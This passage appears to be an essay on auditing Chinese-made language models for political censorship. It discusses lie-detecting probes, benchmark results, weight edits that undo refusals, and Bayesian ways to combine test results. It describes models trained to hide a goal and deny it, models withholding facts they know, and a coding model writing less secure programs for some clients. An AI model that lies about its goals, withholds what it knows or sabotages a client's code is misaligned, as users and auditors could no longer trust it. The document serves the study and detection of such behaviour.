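A probe can also be trained to recognise false statements that a model doesn't believe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls these knowing falsehoods. One of its criteria for belief is that the model reliably states the truth when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.

They trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, mostly artificial, in which the text itself shows whether the last statement is false. They then tested them, without further training, on the 90 censored questions from Casademunt and colleagues. They studied five Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

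After each answer, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score when the reply was "Yes" with its score when the reply was "No". Claude Haiku 4.5 had rated the original answers for falsehood. In every model with at least 9 billion parameters, the probe scored a false answer higher than a true one at least 98 percent of the time. In the smallest model, it did so 61 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the type of probe.

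The researchers also ranked the answers without a probe, using how likely the model was to answer "No" instead of "Yes". This ranking was correct 70 to 96 percent of the time in the Qwen models and almost perfect in Kimi K3. Much of the information is therefore available from the model's output probabilities alone.

The test was easier than a real audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded the 81 to 92 percent of answers that the judge did not rate as clearly true or clearly false. The true answers came from 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could do well by recognising which questions the model usually lies about. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would prevent this. They print one such pair, about Hong Kong's 2019 district elections, in which the false answer got the higher score.

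The more serious problem for this audit is that the political test compared false answers with true ones. An auditor who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist already knows it is false, and wants to know whether the model was lying or guessing. The test doesn't show that the probes can tell lies from guesses. The auditor should first run the probes on ordinary wrong answers about equally obscure people. If those answers also get high scores, a high score for a false answer about Liu isn't a sign of hidden knowledge.

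A more encouraging experiment in the same study used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. In five of the eight models, the probes ranked false denials above honest ones more than 90 percent of the time.

But a probe can detect only a conflict with what the model represents as true. One of the eight models had a hidden goal only when the prompt described the user as a business customer. When the prompt described a free user, the probes seldom flagged its denials as false. A model might likewise treat the Party's account as true when it answers in Chinese, whether it learned that account in pretraining or later. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a model is free of slant.

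### Ranking the evidence

Frank proposes four levels of evidence for claims based on probes. The table uses the same order, but its last level is stricter because it requires specific facts.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe separates the questions used to train it | Almost nothing, since shuffled labels can do as well | Whether the model represents sensitivity at all |
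| A probe works on topics left out of its training | The sensitive topics share something that the model represents | Whether this affects the answers |
| Changing the direction changes the refusals, and equally large control changes don't | The direction helps to cause the refusals | Whether the model knows the facts |
| The model then states specific facts that the prompt didn't supply | The model had the facts but wasn't stating them | When it learned to withhold them, and whether anyone intended it |

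Lie detectors reach the second level when they identify false answers on topics they weren't trained on. The familiarity features reached the third level in Gemma, because strengthening them changed the model's output, but no one has shown this effect for the names of censored people.

As with other forms of elicitation, a failure at the fourth level proves little. If an intervention makes the model bring up Pearl Harbor, the auditor should try a weaker intervention or a different direction before concluding that the model doesn't know the facts.

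## Judging published audits and combining the evidence

Few published audits show that a model stated specific facts it had been withholding. In most, researchers ask a model many questions and report the share of answers that a judge found biased or evasive. This can show that the model behaves differently on some topics, but it seldom shows why.

### Benchmarks that count balanced answers

In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on topics such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and internet censorship. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an automated grader separated balanced answers from refusals, evasions and answers that repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 percent of the time.

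Claude Sonnet 5 scored 70 percent and Mistral Small 92, so the Chinese models should be compared with those scores rather than with 100 percent. The best Chinese model was 29 points behind Claude and 51 behind Mistral.

The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China, which counts against general weakness as the cause. But trained suppression, filtered data and inherited slant could each lower the share of balanced answers on the sensitive questions, so the kind of failure is more informative than the share. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the sensitive questions, which suggests post-training or a filter, since a model that lacks facts is more likely to make something up than to refuse. Answers that repeat the Party's position could also come from state media in the training text.

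Aleph Alpha also reports that Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 followed the Party line in 17 percent of its answers. It attributes this to about 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, or 0.04 percent of the 9.3 million total. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, 30 censored answers were enough to censor a Qwen model on Taiwan, but they made up 3 percent of its training set. Aleph Alpha's explanation is possible, but testing it would require retraining Nemotron without those examples. The company benefits from such findings because it sells AI to governments and businesses as an alternative to foreign systems, but it has published its method and sample answers, which others can check.

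CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), a report on Alibaba's Qwen, shows how easily a description of behaviour turns into a claim about its cause. The article describes Qwen as "programmed for censorship", which implies trained suppression, but its summary says that Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square", which implies missing knowledge. Either could explain why Qwen fails to acknowledge events such as the violent suppression of Hong Kong's 2019 protests. Casademunt and colleagues' tests make missing knowledge unlikely for the earlier Qwen3 models, but an auditor would have to repeat them on the version that CBS News describes.

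A wider comparison by the benchmarking company Vals AI shows how much such results depend on the test set-up. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions, while DeepSeek's latest model refused often. Forcing a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially and made the models more likely to reason about what answer the test expected. Running the Chinese models inside software for coding agents typically made them refuse less and favour China less.

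Ozerov also added a sentence to the prompt saying that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models' answers were more favourable to China when the company was said to be in mainland China than when it was said to be in the United States. The added sentence contains no facts about China, so if a missing fact appears in the answer when the sentence is included, the model had already learned it. A change in tone is harder to interpret, because a model can learn from ordinary text how a mainland company would write.

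### Chinese slogans in answers about other countries

In *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) tested whether political training affects models' answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan, in English and in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer from 0, if it stayed on the subject, to 3, if it barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

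When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. The table shows how often answers scored 2 or 3, excluding questions about Taiwan itself.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, English | Ten most sensitive topics, Mandarin | "What is [country]'s policy regarding Taiwan?", English |
|---|---|---|---|
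| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% | 86% |

The averages don't show how much the models differ in the range of subjects they react to. If the Taiwan question is one of the ten topics, as its high rates suggest, it accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14 percent average, and the other nine topics average only about 6 percent. Kimi reacts to a much wider range. For example, it diverted 69 percent of English questions about how other countries treat their political opposition.

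Scarce training data is a poor explanation for these answers. A model trained on little text about Estonian politics might be vague about Estonia or invent something, but the lack of data would not lead it to discuss China instead. CEIAS also found that the topic triggered the diversions, regardless of the country's relations with China. Inherited slant could explain individual phrases, such as "non-interference in internal affairs", but it is a less convincing explanation for answers that change the subject.

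That leaves post-training and the service, which this study can't separate. The institute reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosting companies that may add hidden instructions or run altered versions. It asked each question once per language and included no non-Chinese model for comparison. The institute acknowledges that the models might behave differently when run locally, so the obvious next test is to put the same questions to the downloaded weights and to an American model.

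CEIAS thinks the diversions probably stem from Chinese regulation. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean anyone wanted this result. A regulator has little to gain from a model that can't describe Australian foreign policy. The developer may have deliberately trained the model to be careful about human rights in China, and that caution may have spread to human rights in other countries.

### Interpretic's edit to Qwen3.8-27B

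In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI questioned a model, changed its weights and asked the same questions again. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Interpretic used Pan and Xu's question set in Chinese, and another language model judged the answers. On 113 politically sensitive questions, the judge classified 98 of Qwen3.8-27B's answers (86.7 percent) as censored. After what Interpretic calls a "targeted weight edit", the number fell to 4 (3.5 percent).

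At least 94 answers therefore changed from censored to uncensored, far too many to be due to chance. If Interpretic ran both versions in the same way, a service-layer filter didn't cause the change, because editing the weights wouldn't switch off separate software. A small edit is also unlikely to have added facts about dozens of unrelated people and protests. The most natural explanation is that post-training had taught the model to withhold or distort what it knew, and the edit disrupted that behaviour.

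Interpretic didn't establish whether the new answers are true, and it warns that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct. A model that has no knowledge of the protest in Pantu can still write a fluent account of it once it stops refusing. A judge looking only for censorship might accept that account, and might also have accepted the answer from Frank's altered Qwen3-8B, which described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square. The count of 94 changed answers therefore doesn't show how many are accurate. Most probably are, given how many facts other researchers have drawn out of earlier Qwen models.

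Interpretic has published neither a paper nor code for its method, so readers can't check whether the edit involved training on factual answers. If it did, some of the facts could have come from that training. Interpretic also doesn't name the judge or say whether a person checked the judge's decisions.

Scoring the changed answers for specific facts, with invented protests as a control, would address both doubts about the answers.

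According to the same news report, SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the earlier Qwen3 models in May 2025 on topics critical of China. The censorship was most thorough in Chinese, also present in English, and less consistent in Finnish. Qwen's commercial service also returned many errors, which SpeechMap interprets as a further layer of filtering. If so, both trained suppression and a service-layer filter were affecting what users saw.

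### Security flaws that depend on the client

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* describes a code security test by Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs models. Hirundo repeatedly asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the same small web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, changing only the sentence in the instructions that named the client. Hirundo then attacked the finished programs with a standard set of exploits.

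At least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the programs written for an American defence contractor, compared with 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the programs for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client. Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

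Because only the client changed, the client's description almost certainly caused the difference in the code. This could have happened because someone trained the model to sabotage particular clients, or because training on political topics had side effects on code. The model could also have learned from ordinary text to write a different kind of program for a defence contractor, with more places for mistakes. Any of these would produce the same percentages, and Hirundo states that it can't tell from its study whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

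The task may also exaggerate the problem. Hirundo chose it because it showed the clearest gap in a sample of 11 tasks. Even if the client made no difference, at least one of 11 independent tests would reach the usual 5 percent significance level about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹¹). Repeating the chosen task many times makes a false positive less likely, but the gap on a typical programming task could still be much smaller.

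Hirundo retrained the model to remove the unwanted behaviour, and the gaps were no longer statistically significant. On Hirundo's own test of 500 political questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4.0 percent. Hirundo argues that this proves the security gaps are in the weights, which is probably true, but a habit learned by accident would be in the weights too. The retrained model also still had one significant gap, between the American contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo suggests that the type of organisation now mattered more than the country.

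Comparing more clients would help separate those two effects. The consulting firm Booz Allen used a list of clients including banks, a drug company, democracy groups, a personal blog and a football fan club, some with a stated nationality and some without. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the firm ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude is a valuable American control because a similar gap in its results would make an explanation specific to China much less likely.

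Both Interpretic and Hirundo publish modified versions of the models they criticise, so reporting a bad score before the change and a good one after it promotes their work. Nobody appeared to have replicated either result by November 1, 2026. Ozerov independently tested several modified Qwen models and found that some were less favourable to China but that the original slant could still reappear.

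### Restrictions in American models

General safety training can produce results that look like targeted censorship. In the Oversight Board's test, the models, most of them American, refused to criticise authorities at a rate 20 percentage points higher for countries that punish such criticism than for freer ones. A general rule against helping users break the law would be enough to make an American model refuse to mock Thailand's king, without any instruction from Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned laws against such criticism. An auditor who saw the same gap in a Chinese model would probably attribute it to regulation.

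According to PBS, the Board asked its questions in English, so scarce text in Thai or Arabic is unlikely to have caused the refusals. The refused requests were also for critical material, which a model can usually write without obscure facts. If the same models accurately answer plain factual questions about those authorities, there is little reason to think anyone targeted the topic.

American models can also use official Chinese wording without any order to do so. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Such wording is more reliable evidence of its source than of why the model used it.

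### What documents add about intent

China's 2023 rules on generative AI are direct evidence that the government wants to control what public chatbots produce. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that subverts state power or undermines national unity. According to CEIAS, the technical standards turn this into a test in which a provider submits 2,000 questions covering the risk categories. The model has to respond acceptably to at least 90 percent of them, by refusing or by answering within approved limits, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions.

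The second limit should discourage excessive refusals, but CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. A company could fill that part of the test with questions about cooking and railways, and its model would pass even if it refused every question about foreign elections. The rules could therefore encourage unintended omissions as well as intended ones.

Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. The lists are secret, so an auditor can't confirm that one contains Liu Xiaobo's name. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The system therefore operates on a large scale, but an auditor can't tell from these totals what any one company did.

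The rules apply less clearly to downloaded weights. Under Article 2, they don't cover research and applications that offer no service to the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically about publishing weights. A company may release the same model it prepared for its regulated service. An auditor who finds an omission in a downloaded model running outside mainland China should therefore be careful about claiming that the law required it.

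Other documents concern the training data. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, describes a curated collection of Chinese text called the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 and says its two purposes are ideological control and better Chinese-language performance. A developer who trained on such a collection would inherit its omissions without removing any documents themselves. The gap would be deliberate on the part of the people who chose the text, even if the developer didn't know about it.

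When a company uses several controls at once, finding one can lead an auditor to miss another. Suppose it removes most accounts of a protest from its training data, trains the model to refuse questions about protests, and blocks the protest's name in its app. Running the weights locally would bypass the app's block, and elicitation might recover a few facts that the data filter had missed. An auditor who stopped there would attribute the model's silence to trained suppression and overlook the accounts removed from the data.

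Documents can also be too general to explain a particular answer. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, argues that the Party is adapting its long-standing geopolitical aims to AI. This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't connect that motive to a specific model's omission of a specific person.

A model's account of its own instructions is model output, not a document. China Media Project (2026) made a Qwen model begin its reasoning with a line about remembering its "fine-tuning knowledge" on China, and the model then listed rules for its answers. The list was the same each time, but the opening line already implied that such rules existed. A more informative result, relayed by CEIAS, is that the rules called for positive answers about China but neutral ones about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. That contrast suggests that Qwen treats China differently,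 but it doesn't show that anyone at Alibaba wrote those rules.

### Combining two tests

An auditor can combine results with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting probability of each cause by how likely that cause was to produce each result. The numbers in this example are invented.

A model fails to describe a protest when asked in Chinese, and the auditor considers trained suppression, filtered data and data scarcity equally likely explanations. In the first test, the model does much worse on the protest than on matched controls. In the second, it gives the missing facts correctly when asked in English.

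| | Suppression | Filtering | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of the shortfall | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance of correct answers in a second language | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The two chances multiplied | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Final probability | 86% | 12% | 2% |

The three products add up to 0.65, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. For suppression, 0.56 / 0.65 is about 86 percent. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out.

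The first test alone would give probabilities of 47 percent for suppression, 47 percent for filtering and 6 percent for scarcity. It can't separate suppression from filtering because both produce a shortfall. The second test separates them if the filter removed English documents as well as Chinese ones. But if the filter mainly searched for Chinese keywords, a filtered model might answer correctly in English half the time. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 in the filtering column lowers the probability of suppression to 58 percent and raises that of filtering to 41 percent.

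The second test also has to count facts rather than tone. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, and measured where their neutral passages stood between arguments for and against. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in those positions as the choice of model did. A more critical answer in English is therefore common across developers and is weak evidence of suppression. A fact that a model gives only in English, such as the date of an arrest, is much better evidence.

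Ideally, the likelihoods would come from running the same tests on models with known histories, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Few such models exist for political topics, so an auditor has to estimate some of the likelihoods and should report how much the conclusion changes under different estimates. The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. If the protest was so obscure that scarcity started at 80 percent and the other two causes at 10 percent each, the same two results would put suppression at 78 percent and each of the other two causes at 11 percent.

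### When two tests are partly the same test

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the results are independent given the cause. Suppose the auditor also asks the questions in French, the model again answers correctly, and the auditor enters 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 a second time. The calculated probability of suppression rises from 86 to 98 percent, whether or not the French result is independent of the earlier one.

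But the French result was largely predictable from the English one. If a filtered model could answer in English because the filter had missed a few documents, the same documents would probably help it in French. If it guessed an easy fact in one language, it would probably guess it in the other. Suppose that, after a correct answer in English, the chance of one in French is 0.9 under suppression and 0.8 under filtering or scarcity:

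| | Suppression | Filtering | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| English and French, treated as independent | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| English and French, allowing for the overlap | 88% | 11% | 1% |

The French test adds very little evidence. Treating it as independent would reduce the remaining doubt about suppression to about 2 percent, when it should be more than 12 percent. The same mistake can arise when two audits use the same question set, or when an auditor counts several elicitation prompts as separate tests. It is safer to treat such results as one test, or to choose the next test for a different weakness. For example, a relearning test with held-back facts would add more than a test in a fourth language.

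The calculation also assumes that only one cause is at work, which is doubtful for a model built under China's rules. The auditor can add a fourth possibility, a leaky filter combined with trained suppression. If this has a 0.9 chance of producing the shortfall and a 0.4 chance of producing correct English answers, and all four possibilities start out equal, the results are:

- suppression alone: 55 percent
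- filtering and suppression together: 36 percent
- filtering alone: 8 percent
- scarcity: 1 percent

Suppression now has a 91 percent chance of playing some part, and filtering has a 44 percent chance. Filtering had only a 12 percent chance in the simpler calculation because the auditor had assumed that finding suppression ruled it out.

### A reporting template

A short audit report should list the observed behaviour, the evidence of knowledge and the evidence of intent separately, so that a reader who rejects one conclusion can still use the rest. The entries below are from an invented audit that uses the two test results from the first calculation.

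| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Model X, full-precision weights run locally, no system prompt, web search off |
| Questions | 100 on ten protests, written before seeing any answers, and 100 frequency-matched controls |
| Behaviour in Chinese | 15 correct answers, 61 refusals, 14 false answers, 10 that steer towards an official account; 70 correct on the controls |
| Scoring | One AI judge; two people coded 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.95 for refusals and 0.60 for steering |
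| Evidence of knowledge | In English, the model states 58 of the 85 missing facts, none of them supplied by the prompt; it confirms 3 percent of comparable facts about invented protests |
| Evidence of targeting | A 55-point shortfall against the controls; no base model available |
| Evidence of intent | National rules on political content; no document that mentions these protests |
| Likely cause | Suppression 86 percent, filtering 12, scarcity 2, assuming a single cause; suppression falls to 58 if the filter missed much of the English text |
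| Untested alternatives | Filtering and suppression together; general safety training |
| Auditor's interests | The auditor sells a modified version of Model X |
| Next test | Retrain on half of the facts and test the other half |
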